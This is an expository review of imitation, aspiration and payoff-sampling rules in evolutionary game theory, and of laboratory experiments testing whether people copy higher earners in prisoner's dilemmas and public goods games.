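Economists have also asked which copying rule an individual should use. Someone who can see only one other person should copy that person if they did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did. This rule is good at finding the better options, but in a prisoner's dilemma without network structure it spreads defection, because defection pays each individual more. Small samples can sustain some cooperation if agents try both strategies themselves instead of copying.

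### Copying in proportion to the difference

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) considered people who repeatedly choose among the same options, such as technologies or restaurants, whose payoffs vary by chance. After each round, a person knows their own payoff and sees what one other person chose and earned. They remember nothing from earlier rounds, and all they know about the payoffs is the lowest and highest possible values. Any two people are equally likely to observe each other.

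Schlag looked for a rule that never lowers a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever payoffs the options give and whatever others are choosing. The expectation is for someone who replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. This is equivalent to requiring that the population's expected average payoff never falls when everybody uses the rule.

A person following such a rule can switch only to an option they have just seen someone use, because any other option might be the worst one. Never switching meets the requirement trivially. Copying anyone who did better doesn't meet it, because a worse option can give a better result by luck.

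Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 10. A safe option always gives 3, and a risky one gives 10 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4. The table shows how often a user of each option switches when they see a user of the other.

| Rule | Safe to risky | Risky to safe | Net shift to the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy anyone who did better | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| Copy in proportion to the difference | 28% | 18% | +10 points |
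| Switch in proportion to one's own shortfall | 70% | 60% | +10 points |

Under the first rule, the population moves towards the worse option, because the risky option loses to the safe one more often than it wins. Under the second, *proportional imitation*, a person copies someone who did better with probability

(observed payoff − own payoff)/(highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

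A safe user who sees a payoff of 10 switches with probability 7/10, while a risky user who earned nothing and sees a payoff of 3 switches with probability 3/10. Large wins are less frequent, but each is more likely to cause a switch.

The net shift of 10 percentage points is the difference between the average payoffs, 1, divided by the payoff range, 10. For any two realised payoffs, the probability of switching one way minus the probability of switching the other is proportional to the difference between those payoffs. Averaged over luck, the net shift is therefore proportional to the difference between the options' average payoffs. Schlag proved that an imitative rule meets the requirement only if its net switching probability is proportional to the realised payoff difference. A lower switching rate would also work but would improve payoffs more slowly, and a higher one would require probabilities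 above 1 when the payoff difference is largest.

The third rule in the table ignores the other person's payoff. A person switches to whatever the other chose with a probability equal to the highest possible payoff minus their own payoff, divided by the range of possible payoffs. This rule raises expected payoffs as much as proportional imitation does, so someone who can see what another person chose gains nothing on average from also seeing what that person earned. Schlag still prefers proportional imitation because people who use it never copy someone who did worse, and they switch less often than they would under any other rule that raises payoffs as fast.

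### What a second observation adds

Schlag (1996), in *Which one should I imitate?*, then let each person see two others. Write x for a person's own payoff, y and z for the two observed payoffs, H for the highest possible payoff and R for the range. If y is higher than x, the recommended rule copies the person who earned y with probability

½ × [(y − x)/R] × [1 + (H − z)/R],

and likewise for the person who earned z.

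When payoffs range from 0 to 10, someone who earned 3 and sees one person who earned 8 and another who earned 5 copies the first with probability 37.5% and the second with probability 12%. If they instead picked one of the two at random and used the rule for one observation, the probabilities would be 25% and 10%.

A person who did badly still provides useful information. If the second person had earned 0 instead of 5, the probability of copying the first would rise to 50%. When both others do as well as possible, someone with the lowest payoff already switches for certain, so the rule cannot respond more strongly to either. It can respond more strongly to one of them if the other does badly.

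When an individual observes two others, no rule is best in every situation. Schlag recommends this rule because it is the best of those that never do worse than proportional imitation with one observation.

Copying the best performer fails the requirement here too. Suppose the safe option pays 2, and the risky one pays 10 with probability 25% and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2.5. Three people all see one another, and two of them use the safe option. The risky user switches with probability 75% and each safe user with probability 25%, so on average 0.75 people move to the worse option and 0.5 to the better one. Copying the best performer did more for cooperation than other rules in the simulations on grids, but it is a poor way to choose between options whose payoffs depend on luck.

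### Word of mouth

Larger samples can also prevent a population from settling on the better option. Ellison and Fudenberg (1995), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning*, studied people who use simple rules to choose between options with uncertain payoffs. Everyone was more likely to end up making the same choice when people communicated less, and populations tended to settle on the better option when each person sampled only a few others.

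A made-up example shows how this can happen. Farmers choose between two crops, and the weather affects all growers of a crop equally. Crop A does better in six seasons out of ten, and crop B does better in the other four. Each season, a fifth of the farmers reconsider and sow whichever crop did better among those they grew or heard about.

Suppose only a few farmers still grow B. After a season that favours A, a fifth of them give it up, so B's share is multiplied by 0.8. After a season that favours B, other farmers can take it up only if they have heard from someone who grows it. B's share is then multiplied by 1.2 if each farmer hears from one other, and by 2 if each hears from five.

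Over ten typical seasons, crop B's share falls by almost half with one conversation per farmer (1.2⁴ × 0.8⁶ = 0.54) but roughly quadruples with five (2⁴ × 0.8⁶ = 4.2). If crop A became rare, it would recover even with one conversation per farmer. So B, the worse crop, dies out when farmers sample few others, but keeps coming back after lucky seasons when they sample more.

This is a choice between options, not a social dilemma. A crop's yield doesn't depend on what other farmers sow, so all farmers gain if they all adopt the better crop.

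### The same rules in a prisoner's dilemma

Schlag extended both rules to games against random opponents, where the rules remain the best choice for people who take their opponents' behaviour as fixed. In a large population, proportional imitation produces the *replicator dynamic*, in which a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to how far its average payoff exceeds the population's average.

In a donation game with benefit b = 5 and cost c = 1, payoffs range from −1 to 5. If half of a large, well-mixed population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors 2.5. After one round of proportional imitation, the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 45.8%, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.83. Defectors earn c more than cooperators regardless of the size of b, so eventually everyone defects.

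A second observation speeds up the decline. Schlag's rule for two observations multiplies the change by 1 + (H − average payoff)/R. This factor is 1.5 here, so the share of cooperators falls to 43.8%. It grows to 1.83 as cooperation disappears, because the second observation is most useful when average payoffs are low.

A network doesn't necessarily change this outcome. Cooper and colleagues proved that, on a large ring, copying one neighbour in proportion to the payoff difference almost certainly eliminates cooperators in every donation game. The closely related pairwise-comparison rule nearly has the property that Schlag requires, because under weak selection its probability of switching one way minus its probability of switching the other way is approximately δ/2 times the payoff difference. The rule therefore serves individuals well when they choose among options with fixed payoffs, but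 it doesn't favour cooperation, however large the benefit.

Imitation on a network can lead individuals to act against their own interests. Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2015), in *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games*, simulated proportional imitation in a game where a single cooperator gives itself and each of its neighbours a benefit of 1 but loses 0.5 by cooperating. On random networks and networks with hubs, each with 10,000 agents, everyone ended up defecting, although any agent could then have gained 0.5 by cooperating.

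When agents imitated, nobody copied cooperation, because a defector next to a cooperator always earns more than that cooperator. When agents instead chose the best reply to what their neighbours had just done, some kept cooperating, and the population reached states where nobody could gain by switching. Schlag's guarantee assumes that an option would give the copier as high an average payoff as it gives the person copied, but in this game a defector's payoff depends on having a cooperator nearby, and the agent who copies it may have none.

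### Copying a partly hidden strategy

So far, a strategy has been a single action that others can see. In repeated games, a strategy is a plan for responding to what happens, and observers see only the parts that get used. Antony, Wu and Szeto (2011), in *Imitation with incomplete information in 2x2 games*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a large, well-mixed population. Each of the 32 possible plans has an opening move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents copy only the moves they have seen the other player make against them.

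For example, Alice always defects and Bob plays Tit-for-Tat, which opens with cooperation and then repeats the opponent's last move. Bob cooperates once, and from then on both defect. If Alice copies Bob, she learns to open with cooperation and to answer defection with defection. She never sees how he responds to cooperation, so she still answers it with defection. Her new strategy is to cooperate once and then always defect.

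The population started with equal shares of all plans and became cooperative whether agents could copy whole plans or only visible moves. The most common plan in both cases was Grim Trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. Grim Trigger was the only plan to survive when agents could copy only visible moves and payoffs had little influence on copying. Tit-for-Tat did worse when agents could copy only visible moves than when they could copy whole plans.

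Antony and colleagues attribute this partly to how easily defectors can learn each plan. Some defectors' plans already contain an unused instruction to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, so these defectors become Grim Trigger players once they copy its opening move. To become Tit-for-Tat players, they would also have to learn to cooperate after exploiting a cooperator, which they never see Tit-for-Tat do in their games. Hidden information makes no difference for agents who simply cooperate or defect, as in the network models.

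### Judging one's own results

Agents can also ignore each other's payoffs. Under an *aspiration rule*, an agent compares its payoff with the level it aspires to. The further its payoff falls short, the more likely it is to switch to the other strategy, even if none of its neighbours uses it. Neither strategy can therefore take over permanently, so the test is again whether cooperators make up more than half the population over the long run.

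Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, showed that under weak selection this happens if

R + S > T + P,

where R and P are again the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and S and T are those of a cooperator and a defector who meet. In the donation game the condition becomes −2c > 0, which is never true. Cooperators are therefore always in the minority, however large the benefit.

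The condition is the same on every network, including networks whose links differ in strength. It also doesn't depend on the levels agents aspire to or on whether they all respond to disappointment in the same way. Zhou and colleagues tested differences in response on all 112 connected networks of six agents. With aspirations, the threshold stayed the same even when all six agents had different response functions, whereas under imitation, changing one agent's function could shift it.

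Networks don't help cooperation here because the rule doesn't make neighbours alike. When payoffs have no effect, agents switch independently, so each neighbour cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does. With averaged payoffs, an agent therefore earns b/2 − c when it cooperates and b/2 when it defects. A network also stops helping imitators as their own weight approaches 1.

The disadvantage is small under weak selection. If the switching probability has the same form as in pairwise comparison, with δ = 0.01 and c = 1, cooperators make up about 49.9% of the population. Zhou and colleagues note that the condition may fail when payoffs matter strongly.

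The result also changes if agents' aspiration levels depend on their strategy. Cooperators are in the majority if defectors aspire to a payoff that exceeds cooperators' aspiration by more than c, because defectors are then dissatisfied more often and so switch more often. As with Wang's cooperators who hold to their strategy, the benefit b does not affect the result, and cooperation succeeds because the model assumes that people give up defection more readily.

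### Trying each strategy several times

An agent that doesn't observe others' results can test both strategies itself before choosing. In *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020), each agent who revises its strategy plays cooperation k times and defection k times, against a new random opponent each time. It then adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff. The population is large and has no network structure, so one might expect defection to win.

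With one trial of each strategy, it does. With two or more, a population of defectors is unstable if the cost of cooperating is low enough. In the donation game, the condition is

b/c > k.

To see why, compare the totals from the two sets of trials. An agent pays kc while testing cooperation and nothing while testing defection, and it receives b from every cooperator it meets. Cooperation therefore comes out ahead if

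b × (cooperators met while cooperating − cooperators met while defecting) > kc.

If b/c exceeds k, meeting one more cooperator while testing cooperation is enough.

Suppose 1% of the population cooperates and agents try each strategy twice. An agent testing cooperation has two chances to meet a cooperator, so about 2% of revising agents find that cooperation did better. This is more than the 1% who already cooperate, so cooperation spreads.

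With one trial of each strategy, cooperation does better only if the agent meets a cooperator while cooperating and a defector while defecting. When 1% of agents cooperate, the probability is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.99%, so cooperation slowly declines. If b/c is below k, the agent has to meet at least two more cooperators while testing cooperation than while testing defection. This almost never happens when cooperators are rare, so they disappear.

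The table shows the long-run share of cooperators for b = 5 and c = 1, calculated from these probabilities.

| Trials of each strategy | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 0% |

With five trials, the outcome depends on how agents break ties. Arigapudi and colleagues proved that if the number of trials, k, is at least two and the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds k, the share of cooperators settles between 28% and 50% and is higher for larger k. For any fixed payoffs, the population settles on defection if k is large enough.

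Agents cooperate in this model because they happen to meet more cooperators when they try cooperating than when they try defecting, and they mistake this luck for an advantage of cooperating. In a very large sample, both sets of trials would contain about the same proportion of cooperators, and defection would earn c more per trial. Enough information about one's own options therefore eliminates cooperation in this model. In the donation game on networks, by contrast, seeing more neighbours either helps cooperation or leaves its threshold unchanged.

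In public goods games with three or more players, one trial of each strategy can be enough to make defection unstable, because a single trial matches an agent with several others. In the linear game with groups of n and k trials of each strategy, the general condition of Arigapudi and colleagues becomes r > nk/(k + 1). In groups of five, defection is unstable when r exceeds 2.5 with one trial, 3.33 with two and 3.75 with three. The threshold approaches the group size as the number of trials grows.

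Arigapudi and colleagues consider two or three trials the most realistic for laboratory experiments, where testing takes time and costs money. They compare their predictions with 29 sessions of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, in which people cooperated 37% of the time on average. With two or three trials, cooperation in the model settles between 24% and 33% if a cooperator's loss against a defector is small enough, and otherwise disappears. The gain from exploiting a cooperator has little effect. In the experiments, too, cooperation fell as the loss grew and didn't depend on the gain.

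The model matches the observed level of cooperation less closely than it appears to from these figures. With two trials, defection wins if a cooperator's loss against a defector is larger than the gain from mutual cooperation, both measured relative to the payoff for mutual defection. In the experiments, the median loss equalled that gain. The model therefore predicts little or no lasting cooperation in about half of the sessions, and an average well below 37%.

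## Experiments in which people see others' payoffs

The models assume that agents tend to copy others who earn more than they do. Experimenters can test this by controlling what people see. When people can see others' earnings, many copy the higher earners, and cooperation falls in public goods games. The effect is weaker on networks, because people's choices depend mostly on what they did in the previous round. None of these experiments varies sample size and own weight the way the models do.

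### Inferring a copying rule from people's choices

In the early network experiments, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, and researchers then looked for a rule that fitted their choices. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) followed Nowak and May's simulations as closely as they could, with people on a 13 by 13 grid. They also reran the simulations at that size with the experiment's payoffs. When simulated agents copied the best performer, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting pattern, and never settled at the level the real players reached.

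Even so, more than 70% of the players' choices matched the choice of the best performer in their neighbourhood. Because there were only two actions to choose from, many of these matches could have occurred without imitation. For example, if 75% of players defect and the best performer is a defector 90% of the time, 70% of choices would match (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) even if nobody looked at anyone's earnings. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, count this experiment among those that found no evidence of imitation.

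A different rule, *moody conditional cooperation*, described the choices better. Under this rule, a person's chance of cooperating depends on how many neighbours cooperated in the previous round and on what the person did in that round, but not on earnings. In 2014, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared several network experiments and concluded that people responded to others' cooperation but not to their payoffs.

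In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the choices of 400 people in 25 groups. In 15 groups, people kept the same neighbours on a square grid, and in the other 10, the neighbours changed after every interaction. People revised their choices similarly in both settings, in a way that doesn't promote cooperation on networks. According to Grujić and Lenaerts, the evidence for imitation in this analysis was only borderline significant.

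If people ignore others' payoffs, the thresholds for copying rules don't apply to them, and a network may not help them cooperate. It doesn't help agents who use an aspiration rule, for example. But fitting rules to people's choices is a weak test of whether they ignore payoffs, because earnings and cooperation are closely linked. People with many cooperating neighbours earn more, and a defector earns more than the cooperators next to them. Someone who reacts only to cooperation will therefore often seem to react to earnings, and vice versa.

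### Showing or hiding neighbours' earnings

Grujić and Lenaerts therefore changed what people could see. They recruited 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, and split them into nine groups of 16, each on a 4 by 4 grid whose edges wrapped round. Everyone played 50 rounds with the same four neighbours and chose one action per round for all four games. Two cooperators earned 5 points each, and two defectors earned 1 point each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator 0. This is the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, plus one point for each player.

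After each round, all participants saw their neighbours' choices. In five of the groups they also saw each neighbour's total earnings for the round. In the other four groups they couldn't work out the earnings, because they didn't know what their neighbours' other neighbours had done.

Cooperation started at about 50% in both conditions and fell to around 30% within about ten rounds. The spread of cooperation and earnings across individuals did not differ significantly between the conditions, but people reacted differently when their neighbours did much better than they did. The table shows the chance that a player switched action, calculated from Grujić and Lenaerts' regression.

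| Neighbours' lead in earnings | Earnings hidden | Earnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 29% | 29% |
| 5 points | 32% | 36% |
| 10 points | 35% | 44% |

People switched more often when the payoff gap was larger, even if they couldn't see the gap. They may have been reacting to their own poor result or to their neighbours' defection. A link between payoff gaps and switching therefore doesn't by itself show imitation, which weakens any study that infers a copying rule from this link alone. The evidence for imitation is the difference between the two columns.

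Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that even that difference has another possible explanation, since seeing a neighbour do well may provoke a stronger emotional reaction. A cooperator who defects out of annoyance at a successful defector makes the same choice as one who copies that defector.

Visible earnings also had a small effect compared with habit. In another of their regressions, having cooperated in the previous round raised the chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points. Each cooperating neighbour raised it by 2.7 points, and seeing neighbours' earnings lowered it by 3.8. The data fit moody conditional cooperation and also show some response to earnings, so the two views of how people choose are compatible.

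The regressions treat some 7,200 decisions as independent. But each person made 50 of them and was influenced by others in their group, so only the nine groups were independent of one another. The results are therefore less certain than the very small p-values suggest. This may be why the regression on individual decisions found that showing earnings reduced cooperation, while the comparison of individuals found no significant difference.

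Grujić and Lenaerts contrast their result with a 2007 experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel, in which some participants saw what each neighbour had earned and others saw only the average earnings of the cooperators and of the defectors around them. Behaviour was the same in both conditions. This would be surprising if people followed the models' rules exactly, because in Eshel and colleagues' ring, an egoist at the boundary switches when it compares averages but not when it copies the best individual. However, both groups of participants could tell which action was earning more, so the experiment couldn't show whether earnings affect behaviour at all.

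### Do static networks sustain cooperation?

Grujić and Lenaerts chose a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5 because Rand, Nowak and colleagues had proposed in 2014 that a static network can sustain cooperation among people if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours. This is the death-birth threshold for a large population, applied to human players. Since each player had four neighbours, Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45–60% of choices to be cooperative. They observed 30–40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

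Other evidence on the proposal is mixed. Most of the earlier network experiments, where cooperation was typically around 20–30%, did not meet the condition, so they don't count against the proposal. A large experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues in 2012 did meet it, yet cooperation was low, and it was no higher in networks whose members had unequal numbers of neighbours than on a grid. But Li and colleagues confirmed the condition in 2018, according to Grujić and Lenaerts.

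The Brussels result is weaker evidence about the copying models than it seems, because the groups were so small. The simple condition that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours puts the threshold for cooperation at 4. For 16 agents with four neighbours each, the exact threshold is 7 under the death-birth rule and 14.3 under the imitation rule, while under pairwise comparison no ratio is high enough. All three rules therefore predict that weak selection opposes cooperators at a ratio of 5. The low level of cooperation is evidence against the simple condition, but it agrees with the theory from which that condition comes.

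A high level of cooperation would not have clearly supported the models either, because people who meet the same neighbours for 50 rounds can reward cooperation and retaliate against defection. Agents in the models can do neither, since they always cooperate or always defect until they copy someone else.

### Whom people observe

People can react very differently to the same amount of information depending on whose results they see. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) tested this in *Imitation* with 162 people playing a market game. Each participant ran one of three firms and chose among five output levels from 20 to 40. Higher total output lowered the price for all three firms, so low output was the cooperative choice. If all three produced 20, each earned 1,200. If all produced 30, each earned 900, and no firm could earn more by changing its output alone. If all produced 40, they earned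 nothing.

Participants knew that their earnings depended on their own and two others' choices, but not how. They played 60 rounds in populations of nine, with three people permanently in each of three roles. In every round, the computer formed three new groups, each with one person from each role. Some participants saw the choices and earnings of their two rivals, the other members of their current group. Others saw those of their two counterparts, who had the same role in the other groups. A third set saw the choices and earnings of all four, and the average earnings of the whole population.

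Suppose every firm produces 30 and one raises its output to 40. Its earnings fall from 900 to 800, but its rivals' earnings fall to 600. The rivals see that it earned more than they did and may copy it. Its counterparts in other groups still earn 900, so they see that producing 40 was a mistake. When firms compare themselves with their rivals, an action that harms the rivals more than the firm taking it can therefore spread, as in the one-link contests on a network.

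Apesteguia and colleagues also simulated agents who copied the best result they saw 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random. The table compares average earnings per round in the second half of the game.

| People observed | Participants | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two counterparts | 805 | 855 |
| Two rivals and two counterparts | 691 | 591 |
| Two rivals | 605 | 205 |

The participants' earnings followed the predicted order, and the differences between neighbouring rows were statistically significant, with six independent populations in each condition. Apesteguia and colleagues assigned the conditions themselves and found no significant difference between them in the first round, so the differences in earnings are good evidence that observing others changed behaviour. But these differences were much smaller than in the simulation, so people were doing more than copying.

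Individual choices showed a similar pattern. Participants either chose the most successful action they had seen or repeated their own in 58% of cases, compared with 35% for random choices with the same overall frequencies. They were more likely to copy the best performer the further it was ahead of them, in line with Schlag's rule. About 10% of participants were nearly pure imitators, whose choices fitted the rule more than 80% of the time. When asked afterwards, many participants said they had deliberately copied successful players, while others said they had chosen at random, looked for patterns or relied on their own past earnings.

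Participants copied rivals more readily than counterparts. This is an odd way to learn, because they didn't know that all roles had the same payoffs, so a counterpart's results were a safer guide to their own prospects. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that people may have an evolved tendency to imitate their direct competitors.

The experiment also shows that the effect of seeing two more people depends on who they are. Participants who saw four others earned more than those who saw only two rivals, but less than those who saw only two counterparts. Lin and colleagues' model of groups leads to a similar conclusion, although the best samples in the model are spread across groups, while the best sample in the experiment left out the participant's own group.

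People may copy their rivals only at first. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran a similar market game for much longer. Their participants didn't know the payoff function either, but saw what every rival produced and earned. The markets became highly competitive within 50 rounds, as expected from imitation. Output began to fall only after about 100 rounds, so a 60-round experiment would have missed the decline. Output eventually dropped far below the level at which no firm can gain by changing its output alone. Models fitted to the choices suggest that people had stopped copying their most profitable rival.

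### People who look for success

In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing, 2015), 200 people, mostly students in Groningen, played four games of 20 rounds each in groups of five. From the second round on, participants could pay a small fee before each decision to see up to four pieces of information from the previous round. For each piece, they chose to see either what a group member had chosen or what that member had earned.

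In 87% of requests, people used their four pieces of information to see either the choices of all four group members or both the choices and the earnings of two. Most people stuck to one of these habits. Of the 145 who asked for information in each of the three interactive games, 69 mainly looked at choices in all three and 23 mainly looked at earnings in all three.

A month later, van den Berg and colleagues invited 160 of these people back and sorted them by habit into 16 groups of people who looked at choices, eight groups of people who looked at success and eight mixed groups. One of the games was a social dilemma. In the first part, a cooperator gave up 20 points and every member of the group, including the cooperator, received 12, which makes this a public goods game with r = 3. In the second part, all amounts were one and a half times as large.

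The payoffs also varied at random, with a standard deviation equal to the amount a cooperator gave up. A cooperator therefore earned more than a defector in the same group about 24% of the time, so someone who saw only two people's earnings could easily misjudge which choice paid better.

In the first round, 36% of choice-watchers and 35% of success-watchers cooperated. Over all 20 rounds, groups of choice-watchers cooperated significantly more than groups of success-watchers and earned more. Mixed groups were in between.

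People reacted differently to the two kinds of information. After seeing choices and earnings, both cooperators and defectors were more likely to switch if the opposite action had earned more. If the difference in earnings was small, they tended to repeat their previous action. In the partial-sample rule, this tendency looks like a high own weight, though it could also be habit.

Among people who saw only choices, those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of the others had cooperated. Those who had just defected switched to cooperation 35% of the time, regardless of how many others had cooperated. When van den Berg and colleagues simulated simplified versions of these reactions, groups that saw only choices again cooperated more.

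People were not sorted at random, so success-watchers may have differed from choice-watchers in other ways, such as competitiveness. The equal start and the simulation make this less likely to explain the whole difference. People asked for information before only about 36% of their decisions, so most choices in these games didn't follow directly from looking at others.

### Public goods games with and without earnings

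A habit of looking at others' choices seems better for cooperation than a habit of looking at their success, but van den Berg and colleagues did not test groups that saw no information about others. *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2017) included such a control. Participants could contribute between 0 and 20 units to a public good in each round, and 288 of them saw no information between rounds. In other conditions, people saw various kinds of social information, including how successful individuals had behaved. Eight of these conditions were designed to test social learning and had 24 people each.

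Social information never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. By the final round, the median contribution was below 3 units in every condition with information, and it was zero in five of the eight social-learning conditions. Cooperation was lowest when people could see how successful individuals behaved. People preferred copying those individuals, who contributed less, to copying the most common behaviour. With only 24 people per condition, the ranking of individual conditions is less reliable than the overall pattern.

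In the control condition, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West also found that people who had contributed less than their group's average tended to contribute more in the next round, and those who had contributed more tended to contribute less. They moved towards the average even though they had seen nothing to conform to. Random variation can produce this pattern, because someone whose contributions vary at random will usually follow an unusually low one with a higher one. To measure conformity, researchers therefore need to know how much people would move towards the group average without any information.

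People can also learn to contribute less without seeing what anyone else earns. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the effect of seeing one's own earnings from that of seeing information about others. In their experiment, 616 people in Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 units each per round and a multiplication factor of 1.6, so each unit contributed returned 0.4 to the contributor. Between rounds, depending on their group, people saw their own earnings, their groupmates' contributions (individually or as an average), both, or neither. They never saw what their groupmates earned.

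| Information shown | Groups | Fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 percentage points |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 |

Average contributions fell from 49% to 18% of what people had when they saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only what others contributed. Showing people their own earnings as well as others' contributions made contributions fall faster than showing contributions alone, even though anyone who fully understood the game could have worked out their earnings from the contributions.

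Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that many people contribute at first because they misunderstand the game, and contribute less as they learn from their own results. Other evidence from the experiment supports this. Before the main game, 82% of participants contributed something when their groupmates were computers that could not benefit, and the average contribution was 41%. Only a quarter correctly answered that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what others do.

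Their other conclusion, that seeing others' contributions has a negligible effect, is less certain. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw contributions than in groups that saw nothing. This difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 21 groups that saw nothing. The confidence interval extends to about 2.2 points per round, which would exceed the effect of adding people's own earnings.

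In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West (2021) used 237 published public goods games to reach a similar conclusion about learning. They reasoned that people should learn faster in smaller groups, where others' choices do less to obscure the effect of their own. Explanations based on fairness don't predict this.

Contributions also fall when people see only their own results, so a fall is not evidence that people copy successful others. In a public goods game, learning from one's own results and copying successful others both lead people to contribute less, because doing so earns them more. The 2017 experiment provides better evidence of copying because it compared what people did after seeing different kinds of behaviour.

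### Sample size and own weight in the laboratory

None of these experiments directly tests the partial-sample rule. Such a test would keep the network and the game fixed, randomly assign people to see the choices and earnings of one, two or more of their neighbours, and randomly redraw those neighbours each round.

Van den Berg and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of sample size, because their participants had to choose between seeing more people and seeing what people earned. But those who saw four people saw no earnings, and those who saw earnings mostly saw two people. The difference in cooperation could come from the number of people seen, the earnings information, or the kind of person who preferred each option. Apesteguia and colleagues did assign participants to see the earnings of two or four others, but they also changed who those others were.

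Burton-Chellew and Guérin came closest to varying own weight, or how heavily people weigh their own results, by showing or hiding people's own earnings. Showing them reduced cooperation, as a higher own weight does in most of the models, but for a different reason. Agents in the models compare their results with those of others, whereas these participants couldn't see others' results and could only notice how their earnings changed with their own contributions. Experimenters can't set own weight directly, but they could estimate it from how often people keep their strategy when everyone they see used the other one and did equally well.

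The size of the network would also matter. On the 16-person grid used in Brussels, the partial-sample formula with equal weights gives a critical ratio of 73 for samples of two and 14.3 for full samples, so selection would oppose cooperation in both cases at any ratio experimenters are likely to use. With 100 people and four neighbours each, the critical ratios are 11.5 and 6.6. In a game with b/c = 9, selection would then favour cooperators if people saw all their neighbours and oppose them if people saw two. The predicted difference is small under weak selection, so detecting it would take many such networks. Fewer would be needed if people respond strongly to payoffs, but the formula may no longer hold in that case.

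People outside the laboratory also don't sample at random. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) points out that experimenters typically assign participants a partner to learn from rather than letting them choose one. In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* (2025), participants could choose, and they clearly preferred to watch high performers, although theory suggested that they could learn more from partners whose choices were more random. They were learning an individual task, not playing a social dilemma. If people choose whom to watch in the same way in a social dilemma, they will see high earners more often than they would in a random sample, and the thresholds for random samples won't apply directly.
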